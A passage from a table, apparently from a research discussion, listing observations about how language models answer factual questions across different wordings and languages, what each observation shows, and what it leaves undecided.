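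| The model fails in one wording but succeeds after a hint or time to reason | The model probably stored the fact, and the wording affects access to it | Whether the extra help let the model work out the answer another way |
| The model gives the same right answer in every wording | It can answer correctly in each of them | Whether it learned the fact once or several times |
| The model gives the same wrong answer in several wordings, more often than tempting options and letter preferences explain | The answers have a common source | Whether that source is one stored belief or the same error in several documents |
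| The model learns an invented fact in one wording and gives it in another, while an untaught model doesn't | Knowledge passed from one wording to the other | Whether both wordings use the same internal representation |
| Training raises agreement only in the format used for training | The training aligned the outputs | Whether it changed what the model stores |
| Replacing one internal state changes the answer in the same way in several languages | Those languages share some of the processing behind that answer | Whether the same holds for other facts |
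| The model is perfectly consistent on every available test | Its answers don't depend on the tested wordings | Whether its words refer to anything, and whether it understands them |
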